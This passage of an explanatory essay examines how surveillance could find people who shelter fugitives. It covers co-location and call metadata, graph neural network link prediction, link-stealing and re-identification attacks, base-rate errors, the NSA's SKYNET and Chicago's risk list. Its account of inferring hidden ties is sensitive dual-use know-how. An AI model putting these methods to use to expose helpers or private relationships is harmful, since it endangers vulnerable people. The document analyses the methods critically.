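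Boing Boing (2016) concluded that a search two hops out from a suspect takes in nearly everyone. This could be true if the search follows every hub, but the researchers' own estimate was far lower, at 25,000 people. The 2016 paper acknowledges that its volunteers were few and unrepresentative, so neither number is precise. Still, because of the hubs, a two-hop limit restricts a search much less than it seems to. Stanford CIS's *Your call and text records are far more revealing than you think* quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who called people's intuitions about "two hops" wildly inaccurate for modern telephone networks.

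An analyst can also ignore the hubs. Court opinions indicated that NSA technicians could do this but apparently weren't required to. The Adamic-Adar score discounts hubs automatically. If two people both call a voicemail number that has 45 million users, that adds about 0.06 to their score, while a shared contact who knows only those two people adds 1.44.

Hubs, the numbers that very many people call, bring huge numbers of uninvolved people within reach of a search, so they matter to anyone whose records an agency might collect. But someone hunting for helpers would delete the hubs, leaving a shorter list with a larger share of real acquaintances. Numbers with a few hundred callers, such as a parish office or a legal-aid line, are harder to classify. Most of their callers are strangers to each other, but a hunter might keep such a number in the graph because of who calls it.

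### Being in the same place

Location records become a graph in much the same way as club memberships. Each column in the table stands for a place at a certain time, such as one café on Monday between two and three, and an edge connects two people who both have a 1 in the same column.

In *Inferring friendship network structure by using mobile phone data* (2009), Nathan Eagle, Alex Pentland and David Lazer tested how well very detailed phone records reveal friendships. They gave 94 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology phones that logged calls and detected other participants' phones nearby. From these data alone, they could infer 95 percent of the friendships that participants reported in a survey. Friends had distinctive patterns in their calls and in when and where they were near each other. Participants' memories of how much time they had spent near each other were less reliable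 than the phone data, and depended on how recent and memorable the meetings were.

The impressive 95 percent figure came from nearly ideal conditions. Everyone in the study belonged to one university and carried a phone that logged the other participants, and a survey provided known friendships to compare with the data. The figure also doesn't measure how many ordinary colleagues the method would have mistaken for friends.

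David Crandall and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Inferring Social Ties from Geographic Coincidences* (2010), using sparse data about many people. They compared 38 million photos on the photo-sharing site Flickr with the friendships that about half a million users had declared there. As Knight explains in *Online photo coincidences betray your friends*, they divided the world into cells about 80 kilometres wide and counted a coincidence whenever two people took photos in the same cell on the same day. Two random users had a 0.0134 percent chance of being friends on the site. After three coincidences the chance was 5 percent, and after five it was nearly 60 percent.

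According to *Not-so-confidential confidantes* (2010), a Cornell University press release, three coincidences could predict a social tie "with high probability". Only 5 percent of pairs with three coincidences had declared a friendship, though that is hundreds of times better than chance. Some of the other pairs may also have known each other. Crandall thought his figures were probably too low, because many users kept their contacts private or ignored that part of the site. He also acknowledged that people may take more photos when they are out with friends, which would raise the figures.

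A simple model from the same research explains why the chance rises so steeply. It has 7,500 people, who each have one friend, and 100 places to go. Every day, each pair of friends has a 5 percent chance of going somewhere together. Otherwise, they each pick a place at random, as strangers do. Two strangers end up in the same place on 1 percent of days, and two friends on 5.95 percent (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595).

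Each coincidence multiplies the odds of friendship by 5.95. The odds start at 1 to 7,498, since only one of the other 7,499 people is the friend. After three coincidences they are 5.95³/7,498, which is a probability of about 2.7 percent. After five they are almost exactly even. (This leaves out the days when the two people are in different places, each of which lowers the odds by 5 percent.)

In this model, the method also works badly when people have few places to go. If there are only 20 places, as in a small neighbourhood, two strangers coincide on 5 percent of days and two friends on 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.05), or 9.75 percent. Each coincidence then multiplies the odds of friendship by only 9.75/5, or 1.95, and after five of them the chance of friendship is still only about 0.4 percent. Repeated coincidences at the same bus stop may just mean that two people live nearby, while people whose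 photos coincide in Lisbon, Oslo and Kyoto probably know each other.

Repeated coincidences, in which two people are in the same place at around the same time more than once, are also rare. *Emergence of encounter networks due to human mobility* used check-ins on the app Foursquare in New York and Tokyo, and found that the number of pairs with n coincidences fell roughly as 1/n³. Pairs with five coincidences were thus about 1/125 as common as pairs with one. The researchers said they did not know whether any of these people were friends or relatives.

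Researchers avoid mistaking neighbours for social contacts by leaving out everyday places. *Disaster-induced behavioral change restructures social networks toward bonding ties* (2026) excludes places in the areas around people's homes and workplaces, and describes what remains as opportunities to interact, not as friendships. This method suits research on how communities respond to disasters, but it would work poorly for finding someone sheltered in a spare room, since most of the help happens at home. Including homes would make it hard again to tell social contacts from neighbours.

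Newer models use more than the number of times two people were in the same place at about the same time. *TraXion* (Hsu, Shahabi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on records of who went where, when and for how long. The model is trained to detect visits that the researchers have altered and to match visits to the person who made them, which teaches it a summary of each person's habits. It also compares each visit with those of other people who were there at about the same time. After further training on examples of known social ties, it predicted such ties better than more specialised methods on public datasets. The same design also worked on company login records and hospital data.

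Methods for inferring social ties from shared places have improved since Crandall's photo study, but researchers still test only whether two people have a tie.

### The nurse, the landlord, the sister and the rescuer

Suppose a woman rings a man every Tuesday, then goes to his flat for half an hour. She could be his nurse, his landlord, his sister, or a rescuer bringing him false papers. The call and location records would be the same in all four cases.

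More records could distinguish some of these roles. A nurse probably makes similar visits to other flats, and a landlord receives money. However, even if the records identify the woman's role, she may not know that she is helping someone hide. The woman who took in Erna Segal believed that Segal was a soldier's wife.

Even a suggestive sequence of calls may not show whether one person helped another. The Stanford project participant who called Planned Parenthood had a long early-morning call with her sister two days before. In a place where helping someone get an abortion is a crime, an investigator might suspect the sister. But the sister could have offered to drive her, begged her not to go, or talked about something else.

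Phone users sometimes label their relationships themselves. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026), 465 participants let a language model analyse data from their phones, including contacts, calendars, locations and a few photos. The model often made accurate and invasive guesses about the participants and people in their social circles. The researchers noticed that people often use a contact's "organisation" field to record how they know someone, such as through a dating app. Such an entry indicates how two people are connected, which a call log can't do, and the person it describes may not know it exists. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) argues that relational data "rarely belong to only one person" and that records should include the source of any claim about a relationship. This matters because some sources, such as a nickname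 in somebody's phone, are weak evidence.

Other ties leave no record. *Turnover in close friendships*, which used three years of mobile phone records from a southern European country, acknowledges that such records miss meetings in person, landline calls and social media. The researchers still consider them useful for studying close friendships, because people tend to contact friends more the closer they feel to them. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary friendships but much less reliable for people in hiding.

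### Is metadata less revealing than content?

When the NSA's collection of phone records became public in 2013, its defenders stressed that nobody was listening to the calls. Mutchler quotes President Obama saying that the agency was "not looking at content", and Senator Dianne Feinstein telling reporters that "this is just metadata". In Britain, according to Boing Boing, the Home Secretary Theresa May compared this kind of data to an itemised phone bill.

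The intelligence agencies' argument that the content of calls is more sensitive than the metadata has some merit. A recording can show that someone offered a fugitive a bed, while a call record shows only that they spoke. In interviews for *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), several people in rural Togo also said that the content of calls and texts was much more sensitive, because it held "secrets". One man thought that mobile-money records could expose an affair but call records could not, because his wife would know that he was exchanging something with the person he paid but not what he had said on the phone. McKenna went after the suffragettes' subscribers for a similar reason.

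Defenders also argue that restricting mass surveillance to metadata makes it less invasive. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* calls this argument at least partly flawed, because machine learning can find patterns in metadata that reveal sensitive content. The heart monitor and the rifle shop are small examples, and neither required very sophisticated methods.

Whether metadata is less revealing than content depends partly on what somebody wants to find out. Content is usually better evidence of what two people did. Metadata is often better for working out who knows whom, because every call produces the same few facts, which a computer can easily compare across millions of people. Metadata is also harder to disguise. People who expect a wiretap can talk in code, as some mafia suspects do, but the code doesn't hide the fact that they called. People hunting for helpers first need to find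 out who knows whom, and in a country that punishes contact itself, as Germany did by 1941, they may not need to find out anything else. The claim that metadata is less revealing is therefore mostly wrong when the aim is to find helpers.

Encrypting messages does little to change this. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026), a paper about messages between AI agents, explains that protecting the content of messages and protecting the graph of who contacts whom are independent problems. A network has to know where to deliver a message, so if senders and recipients have permanent addresses, anyone who can observe the traffic can work out who is contacting whom without reading the messages. According to *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission*, numerous third parties now receive phone call metadata, in addition to the companies that connect the call. A woman who calls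 a friend to ask whether the spare room is free may therefore leave a record of the call with companies she has never heard of.

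## What do graph neural networks add?

The link prediction scores described so far use only the pattern of edges, and somebody has to choose the formula in advance. A *graph neural network* (GNN) learns its formula from examples. It can also use facts about each person, such as their age or how many calls they make. It combines each person's data with their neighbours' data to produce a list of numbers called a *representation*.

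*A Survey on GNN-based Link Prediction* (2026) names hand-designed scores, such as common neighbours, and simpler representation learning as the two classic approaches to link prediction. A GNN could beat both in a search for helpers if helping someone leaves a pattern in the records that nobody has thought to put into a formula.

### One round of message passing

GNNs work by *message passing*. In each round, every person receives their neighbours' representations, averages them, and mixes the average with their own. A common version of the formula is

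new h(u) = ReLU(W₁ × h(u) + W₂ × the average of h(v) over every v in Γ(u))

Here h(u) is the representation of person u, and Γ(u) is the set of u's neighbours. The model learns the weights W₁ and W₂ during training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the model learn more than a plain weighted average.

In the club example, Ruth has an edge to Sam, and Sam has one to Tess. Suppose each person's representation is a single number, their calls per day, and both weights are 0.5.

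| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Sam | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Tess | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the first round, Sam's neighbours average (8 + 0)/2 = 4, so his new number is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. Tess's only neighbour is Sam, so hers is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

In the second round, Ruth's calls start to affect Tess, although no edge connects them. If Ruth had made no calls, Tess would have ended with 1 instead of 2. Each round carries information one hop further. Most models stop at two rounds because more rounds make everyone look too similar. The three numbers in the table started between 0 and 8, and already range only from 2 to 4.

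### From two people to one score

To predict an edge, a program has to turn two representations into one score. A simple way is to multiply them and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1:

score(u, v) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = a × h(u) × h(v) + b

With a = 0.5 and b = −4, Ruth and Sam score 0.88, Ruth and Tess score 0.50, and Sam and Tess score 0.27. Ruth and Tess score higher than Sam and Tess, even though Sam and Tess have an edge and Ruth and Tess don't. No choice of a and b can score both true edges above Ruth and Tess, because the product for Ruth and Tess (8) lies between the other two (12 and 6). Training therefore adjusts W₁ and W₂ as well, and real models give each person a list of numbers instead of one. Some models also join two people's lists end to end and learn how to compare them.

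All this training requires labelled pairs. Researchers usually take recorded edges as the "yes" examples and draw the same number of random pairs with no recorded edge as the "no" examples. A pair with a secret tie can therefore be among the "no" examples. This rarely happens in a large graph, so it does little harm to training, but a test can count a correct guess about a secret tie as a mistake.

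### Results on criminal and corruption networks

*Machine Learning Partners in Criminal Networks* (Lopes, da Cunha and colleagues, 2022) uses two networks of people implicated in political corruption, 2,695 in Spain and 404 in Brazil. Two people are linked if they were involved in the same scandal. A third network, from the Brazilian Federal Police, links 23,666 criminals and suspects by shared investigations or by personal ties that investigators uncovered.

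The researchers' program took short random walks through each network and gave similar representations to people who often appeared on the same walks. A simple classifier then made the predictions. This method did not use a GNN. A year later, Ribeiro, Lopes and colleagues repeated the tasks on the same data with a GNN that used two rounds of message passing (*Deep Learning Criminal Networks*, 2023). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

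| Task | Random walks | GNN |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ties, Spanish corruption | 98 | 99 |
| Missing ties, Brazilian corruption | 96 | 98 |
| Missing ties, police network | 87 | 73 |
| Type of tie, police network | 74 | 99 |
| Future ties, Spanish corruption | 80 | 90 |
| Future ties, Brazilian corruption | 65 | 80 |

For missing and future ties, the tests contained equal numbers of true and false pairs, so guessing would score 50 percent.

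The near-perfect scores for predicting missing ties in the corruption networks are less impressive than they look, because everyone in a scandal has an edge to everyone else in it. If 20 people took part and the researchers hide a fifth of all edges, two participants whose own edge is hidden will still share 11 or 12 visible neighbours on average, while most random pairs share none. Counting common neighbours would probably also do very well here, as it did on the Mafia's meetings, but neither study tried it.

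The police network is more like the records that someone hunting for helpers would have. People in it have three recorded contacts on average, compared with about 20 in the Spanish network, and some of the ties are personal. The GNN did much worse than the older method on the police network. It had slightly less training data, since Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on 80 percent of the edges and Lopes and colleagues had used 90 percent. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that GNNs need more data. If so, GNNs are at a serious disadvantage in a search for people who leave few records.

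The GNN's largest gain was in sorting ties by type. The police had labelled 17,827 ties as criminal, non-criminal (such as family or friendship) or mixed. Labelling every tie criminal would be right 54 percent of the time. The older method was right 74 percent of the time but recognised only 55 percent of the mixed ties, while the GNN classified almost all ties correctly.

Of these tasks, this one comes closest to telling a helper from a mere contact, and 99 percent is a striking result. But the program was given the existing ties, and the police had investigated everybody in the network. The random split may also have made the task easier, because ties from one investigation probably tend to have the same label, and some of them would be in the training data and others in the test. Lopes and colleagues found that their program did best when it copied the label of the single most similar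 tie in the training data, which fits this explanation. A better test would hold back whole investigations from the training data.

Predicting future ties is a fairer test because it uses only scandals that were already known. The GNN's gains of 10 and 15 points are substantial, but they are probably a little too high because they come from the representation sizes that scored best on the test data. The method also could only predict ties between people who had already been in a scandal.

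Ribeiro and colleagues also estimated how much money changed hands between 1,126 people and companies in a laundering case. The GNN explained about 90 percent of the variation in the amounts (on a logarithmic scale), up from 64 percent. The model only estimated amounts for pairs already known to have exchanged money, so the result doesn't show that it could identify donors such as the suffragettes' subscribers, whom McKenna hoped to pursue.

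So a GNN can do much better than an older learning method on some tasks, but these studies don't show how much better it does than counting common neighbours. None of them trained a model on one network and tested it on another. The kind of GNN they used can in principle handle people who were not in its training data, but Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that they limited this ability by starting from representations produced by random walks on the same network. A police force therefore could not apply their model of Spanish corruption directly to a church congregation.

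### Recognising people by their pattern of calls

GNNs have a clearer advantage in re-identification, which means working out whom an unnamed record belongs to. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) studied 35 weeks of phone records from 43,606 subscribers of one mobile carrier. The records had random codes in place of phone numbers and included the time, type and direction of each contact and the length of each call.

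Suppose that somebody knows one week of a woman's calls and wants to find her in older records, where she and all her contacts have different codes. The program turns each person's week into a representation, then looks for the closest match. To train it, the researchers used groups of three: two different weeks from one person and a week from somebody else. The error for each group is

max(0, d(same person) − d(different people) + λ)

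where d is the distance between two representations and λ is a safety margin. If the same person's two weeks are 0.4 apart, the different people are 0.5 apart and λ is 0.2, the error is 0.1. Training changes the weights to reduce such errors, so that each person's weeks move closer together and other people's move further away.

When the program had the woman's calls and those of her contacts, its first choice was right 52.4 percent of the time, and the right person was among its top ten 77.2 percent of the time. With only her own calls, its first choice was right 14.7 percent of the time, so her contacts' records made her much easier to recognise. Accuracy fell slowly as the gap between the two sets of records grew, and was still 24.3 percent after 20 weeks. The program did about equally well on people it had not seen during training, though their records came from the same carrier.

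An earlier method from 2014 got only 0.3 percent right on the same task, although its AUC was a respectable 0.868, compared with 0.998 for the new method. An AUC of 0.868 means that a wrong candidate ranks above the right one about 13 percent of the time. With 43,605 wrong candidates, more than 5,700 people rank above the right one on average.

Creţu and colleagues also tested the program on Bluetooth records of which students' phones had been near each other. It identified the right person out of 587 students 26.4 percent of the time using only direct contacts.

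Re-identification can put a name to a node whose ties are already in the data, but it doesn't predict new ties. If a searcher finds a target in old, supposedly anonymous records, they can see when and how often the target was in touch with each contact, then try to identify those contacts too. Changing SIM cards may not protect a helper who keeps calling the same people at the same times. She may be easier to recognise than the fugitive because she is trying to keep up an ordinary life and he is not. The researchers didn't test this, but their program did visibly worse in weeks with a national holiday, which suggests it relies on people's routines.

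In these experiments, the person being sought was always in the data. A program that picks the closest match will name someone even when that person isn't there.

### Models that leak their edges

People who have never seen the graph can also use a GNN's output to learn about connections in it. Suppose a social network trains a GNN to detect fake accounts, using its private records of who knows whom, and lets an outside company see the model's output for each account. Even if that output is only a score, such as "3 percent likely to be fake", the company may be able to work out who is connected to whom.

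This is possible because message passing makes neighbours' numbers more alike. In the three-person example, two rounds shrank the gap between Ruth and Sam from 6 to 1. Someone who sees only the final numbers could guess that two people with very similar numbers share an edge. Researchers call this *link stealing*. The guess can be wrong when people are two hops apart, because their numbers can also become more alike, as when the gap between Ruth and Tess shrank from 8 to 2.

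*Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) introduced the attack and tested it on eight graphs of scientific citations or chemical data. Using only the model's outputs, the attack achieved AUCs ranging from 0.635 on a chemical graph to 0.959 on a citation graph. Knowing some of the true edges helped most, raising the AUC to between 0.88 and 0.97.

The tests used equal numbers of connected and unconnected pairs. When He and colleagues made the program give a yes-or-no answer on the citation graph where it did best, it found 99 percent of the edges, but 21 percent of the pairs it flagged had no edge. Part of the success had little to do with any leak, because comparing the papers' own attributes alone gave an AUC of 0.878 on that graph.

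The paper also tested whether an attack trained on one graph would work on another. Training on one citation graph gave an AUC of 0.965 on a second. Between two of the chemical graphs, the AUC fell as low as 0.514, barely better than guessing. Methods like these can work across graphs that are similar enough, but they may fail even between graphs from the same field.

Citations and molecules are poor stand-ins for friendships. Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, included a real social network of 7,624 users of the music site LastFM, where an edge means that two users follow each other. They compared attacks that used the model's outputs with ordinary link prediction:

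| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Common neighbours, Jaccard and preferential attachment | 0.786 |
| Those scores plus users' attributes | 0.866 |
| Model outputs, with no knowledge of the graph | 0.850 |
| Model outputs, attributes and the surrounding graph | 0.930 |

The outputs alone were thus more informative than the three similarity scores together, and adding the outputs to everything else raised the AUC from 0.866 to 0.930, a moderate gain. On two graphs of products that customers bought together, the similarity scores alone reached 0.93, and the best attacks added only two to four points. In all these tests, the attacker had similar data to practise on from the other half of the same network, which someone outside the organisation might not have.

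Later researchers report higher figures. In *Large Language Models for Link Stealing Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2024), Guan, Zhu and colleagues gave a language model the text of two papers and the GNN's outputs for them, and had it predict whether the papers were linked. It was right 90 to 97 percent of the time when trained on some known links, and about 84 percent of the time without any. All four graphs were citation graphs, where a paper's title and abstract already suggest what it might cite.

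*DM4Steal* (Chen, Ma and Zheng, 2024) reconstructs graphs with a diffusion model, which learns to rebuild data from noise. It reports an average AUC of 0.94, and 0.87 when the attacker had only a similar graph to learn from. Reconstructing one graph of 2,708 papers took about two hours, and the computation grows with the square of the number of nodes. The graphs again came from citation and biochemical data.

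More recent work treats this kind of leak as a standard risk. *GRID* (2025), which proposes a defence, describes attacks that infer links from similar outputs as general and practical. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tests three kinds of privacy attack, including link inference.

Deleting an edge after training may not remove its traces from the model. *Unlearning Inversion Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports serious weaknesses in existing methods for making a GNN forget part of its graph. *Lethe* (2026) uses link stealing to test whether an attacker can still detect deleted edges after such methods are applied. A helper who persuades a company to delete the record of her friendship with a fugitive might therefore remain exposed through a model the company had already trained.

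However, a model can only leak what was in its data. If the company never recorded the friendship, an attacker cannot recover it in this way, but may still guess it from what the two people have in common.

### Where would labelled helpers come from?

All these link predictions are about whether two people are connected, and training examples for that are fairly easy to find. *Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks* (2025) describes how an attacker can train a model on the friendships that social network users leave public, then use it to guess the ones they hide.

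To predict who is a *helper*, a program needs examples of people already identified as helpers. A persecuting government mostly has the helpers it caught. There may be few of them, and they probably differ from those it didn't catch, because whatever led to their arrest also determined who became an example. A model trained on the Dutch-Paris arrests, which never reached the group's leaders, would be best at finding people like those arrested.

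Suppose a town has 100 helpers, of whom 20 are couriers and 80 are hosts. Couriers travel and phone a lot, so the police have caught seven of them but only three hosts. The training data labels these ten as helpers and everyone else in town as not helpers, so 35 percent of the couriers are labeled as helpers, compared with about 4 percent of the hosts. A model that matches the labels perfectly will rate couriers as roughly nine times more suspicious than hosts, although everyone in both groups helped. Ordinary residents who live much like the hosts would lower the hosts' scores further.

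A standard test would not reveal the problem. If the police hold back some of the ten arrests from training to check the model, the model may do well, because those people are also mostly couriers. The test would also count it as an error when the model correctly flags a host whom nobody has caught.

Ribeiro and colleagues had a milder form of this shortage when they tried to predict which people would be involved in a second corruption scandal. They could begin only in 2010 for Spain and 2009 for Brazil, because before then there were too few known repeat offenders to train a model on. Average accuracy was about 80 percent, but in both countries the model missed some of the people who reoffended every year. The researchers suspect that a person's place in the network does not fully explain reoffending. It may explain helping even less, because helping can also depend on practical things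 such as having a spare room.

*Link Inference Attack on Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graphs* (2026) also provides weak evidence that rare labels are harder to infer. Its program tried to recover hidden facts from a large database. Its first guess was right 74 percent of the time for film genres, but never for a rare kind of fact with only 122 examples in the database. The researchers could test only three cases of the rare kind, but the result is to be expected when a program has so few examples to learn from.

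The label "helper" is also unclear, because some people help without knowing it. If the police apply it to the woman who took in Erna Segal, they train the model to flag ordinary landladies, but if they leave her out, they lose one of the few examples of a host. A government could avoid this problem by training on contact alone and treating every predicted contact of a target as a possible helper, but its list would then include the dentist and the hairdresser again.

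## How often would these methods accuse the wrong person?

A government that trained a model on the helpers it had caught would have to run it on everybody else, and almost none of them are helpers. Suppose that 100 people in a region of 1,000,000 are helping people in hiding, and that a program flags 90 percent of these helpers and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 90 helpers and wrongly flag 9,999 other people. Nobody has shown that a program can find helpers anywhere near this accurately.

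| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers | 90 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The program flags 10,089 people, of whom 90 are helpers. Its precision is therefore 0.9 percent, or about 111 people wrongly flagged for every helper it identifies.

The cause is the low *base rate*, which is the share of a population that really belongs to the category sought. Here it is 1 in 10,000. The general formula is

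precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

In this case, precision is 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999), or about 0.9 percent. False alarms make up nearly all of the denominator, so precision would stay just under 1 percent even if the program caught all 100 helpers. For half the people on the list to be helpers, the program could wrongly flag only about one person in 11,000.

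A searcher can also start with a smaller group. In a congregation of 1,000 people with 50 helpers, the same program would flag 45 helpers and about 10 others, for a precision of 83 percent. This makes Braun's finding about minority churches more dangerous than it first appears, although the 1 percent false-alarm rate probably wouldn't hold among people with such similar lives.

A program can produce the bad list and still have an excellent AUC, which is calculated by comparing a random helper with a random non-helper. The chance that the program flags only the helper is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. The chance that it flags both or neither is 0.108, and these ties count half, so the AUC is 0.891 + 0.054 = 0.945. Because this calculation doesn't include the number of non-helpers, the AUC would be the same with 1,000 of them as with 999,900. But with 1,000, the program would wrongly flag 10 people instead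 of 9,999, and precision would be 90 percent.

### The NSA's search for couriers

*SKYNET* (2012), a set of leaked NSA slides, describes the agency's search for couriers who helped al-Qaeda's senior leaders by carrying messages. The agency started with seven phones that belonged to known couriers and about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan.

The program looked for people whose phone use and travel resembled those of the seven couriers, rather than following calls outward from the couriers' phones. It compared people on 80 measurements, such as the number of incoming calls and the number of cell towers a phone had used. The analysts hid each courier's phone in turn, trained a classifier on the other six and on ordinary phones, and checked whether it could pick out the hidden one. They used 100,000 random phones for comparison and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

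The classifier wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the ordinary phones when it was allowed to miss half the couriers. The rate fell to 0.008 percent after training examples were added from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier".

These rates are very low, but the population was large. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates that 0.18 percent of 55 million is about 99,000 false alarms. The lower rate would still give 4,400. If Pakistan had 1,000 such couriers, the program would find 500 of them, and about one in ten flagged phones would belong to a courier. If it had 100, about one in ninety would. The lower rate is also uncertain because it is based on only eight false alarms among 100,000 phones. Four more in the test would have raised the estimate for the whole country to 6,600.

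Instead of using that cut-off, an agency can look only at the highest scores. Among the top 500 phones, the NSA was already monitoring 21, while a random 500 would have included 0.64 on average. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". The result is much better than chance, but it measures agreement with the agency's earlier suspicions, so any phone the agency had wrongly suspected would still count as a success.

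The slides' main example shows how this can happen. The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The analysts labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and noted that he worked for Al Jazeera. In The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist Al Qaeda Member* (2015), he denied belonging to either group. The slides contain no evidence for the label, but they include a watch-list number, which suggests that the government suspected him before the program scored his phone.

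Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received his taped messages. The program may have worked as designed in flagging him, since a reporter who travels to meet al-Qaeda's leaders and returns with a tape moves much like a courier. The mistake would be to conclude that he was a member. Doctors, lawyers and aid workers who deal with hunted people could be misidentified in the same way.

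Nobody outside the government knows how the NSA used these scores, if it used them at all. The slides call the results preliminary, and the agency declined to answer The Intercept's questions. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* concluded that the program was likely involved in choosing people to kill. The best support for this is former NSA director Michael Hayden's 2014 remark that "we kill people based on metadata". But he was not talking about SKYNET in particular, and a courier is often more useful to follow than to kill, as when the CIA found bin Laden by tracking one.

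Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says such analysis was more likely one of several sources people weighed before a strike. It warns that even then, a person's associations could gradually replace their actions as the reason for treating them as a fighter.

Zaidan later sued, arguing that SKYNET had probably put him on a US kill list. According to Midpage's *Zaidan v. Trump*, the court dismissed his claims for lack of standing, so it did not decide how the government used the program.

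### Chicago's list

Much more is known about the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago's police began testing in 2013 to reduce gun violence. The first version linked people in a network if police had arrested them together. A person's risk score depended on how many people one or two links away had later become homicide victims. The model was meant to predict who would be killed, not who would shoot somebody.

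In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) followed the 426 people on the list for a year. The police had left off some people with similar scores, so the researchers could build a comparison group with much the same ages, arrest records and contacts. They also examined the city's monthly homicides, interviewed district commanders and sat in on police management meetings.

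The list included three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims that year, a recall of 0.7 percent. It named 426 people, so its precision was also 0.7 percent. The people on it had 233 times the average resident's risk of being killed, but the model was still wrong about more than 99 percent of them.

People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than the matched comparison group, and the city's homicides were already falling before the list came out. But listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although that figure is based on only nine arrests among them and five in the comparison group.

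The police department's explanation was that officers looked for suspects after a shooting by going through the list, which was meant to identify possible victims. Saunders and colleagues think this may have helped solve some crimes, and they found no good evidence that the programme caused more shootings. But they counted arrests, so we can't tell from their result how many of the nine were guilty.

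In Fortune (2016), Hollywood blamed the programme's failure more on how the police carried it out than on the idea of prediction. He is partly right, because commanders got almost no guidance on what to do with the names, and the list never came up in more than two-thirds of the presentations that the researchers watched at management meetings. But even a perfect response could have saved at most the three victims who were on the list.

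Later versions may have been more accurate. The developers reported that 29 percent of the top 400 people were involved in gun violence within 18 months, which means that 71 percent were not. The 29 percent figure counts anyone involved in a shooting and covers a longer period, so it can't be compared with the 0.7 percent who died.

### Does human checking solve the problem?

Defenders of such systems reply that a score only ranks leads and is not an accusation, and that a person checks each lead before anyone acts on it.

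Checking by investigators can make the list much more accurate. Suppose that they check all 10,089 people in the first example, confirm 90 percent of the helpers and wrongly confirm 1 percent of the others. They end up with 81 helpers and 100 innocent people, so precision rises from 0.9 percent to 45 percent. However, this works only if the investigators make different mistakes from the program. If they rely on the same phone records, or assume that the program was right, they might wrongly confirm 10 percent of the others. The final list would then include 1,000 innocent people, and precision would be 7.5 percent.

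*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a computer's output over other evidence or one's own judgment. The Chicago evidence shows how badly people can misread a score, though it doesn't measure automation bias directly. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) explains that by then anyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, even for a minor, non-violent offence. Nearly 400,000 people had one, and police records identified 16.3 percent of them as gang members. One district commander guessed that the figure was about 95 percent, counting associates, and an intelligence officer thought it was 100 percent.

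These people's judgment was supposed to correct the program's mistakes. Two commanders knew of no formal training. The scores went almost two and a half years without an update, and every sworn officer could look them up.

After 2001, FBI agents investigated tips from Stellar Wind, an NSA programme that collected data on Americans' calls and emails in bulk without warrants. FBI lawyers later reviewed a sample of the tips from 2001 to 2004. According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report shows doubts about value of NSA*, 1.2 percent of these had made a "significant contribution", which could mean identifying a terrorist, deporting a suspect or recruiting an informant. A second review found that none of the leads from the programme's wiretaps between August 2004 and January 2006 had been useful.

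The agents could evidently recognise bad leads, but the bureau kept investigating them. Truthdig's *Bush's Wiretaps Now Even More Warrantless* quotes a report by government inspectors general, according to which many FBI witnesses felt that "the mere possibility" of useful information justified the work. Gant News reports that FBI officials still called the programme useful.

Checking can do harm even when the checker reaches the right answer. Robert McDaniel was one of the first people on Chicago's list, though his criminal history consisted of marijuana possession and illegal gambling, according to Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*. Officers kept stopping by his house and the shop where he worked. Neighbours decided he must be an informer, a visit from documentary makers made them more suspicious, and he was shot twice.

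His case is extreme, but the visits were common. Police, social workers and community leaders went to the homes of more than 1,300 people with high scores, and Upturn notes that the visitors also spoke to mothers and girlfriends. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot*, a leader of the effort said that 21 percent of the people they reached had asked for help and fewer than 9 percent had been shot since. The offer of help was real, but without a comparison group these figures can't show whether the visits reduced shootings.

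Elsewhere, sheriff's deputies made more than 12,500 checks on people on a similar list, according to a newspaper investigation described in The Markup (2021). At least one in ten of those people were minors.

For someone sheltering a fugitive, the main danger is the human review that follows a flag. An officer who comes to ask questions may hear the person hiding. Review protects people who were wrongly flagged if the reviewer would let them go, but in a hunt for helpers it also narrows a list of 10,089 names to the addresses of the 90 who are helping.

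### When arrests become data

Arrests based on predictions also change the data for the next prediction. Two hypothetical districts, North and South, each have 10,000 homes, and someone is hiding in 200 of them. By chance, police have made six arrests in North and four in South. They can search 100 homes a year, and they search only in the district with more arrests.

Somebody is hiding in two percent of homes, so each year's searches lead to about two arrests, all of them in North. After five years, the count is 16 in North and 4 in South. Going by the record, North now appears to have four times as many helpers. The police can point out that their searches there keep succeeding, and they would have learned otherwise only by searching South.

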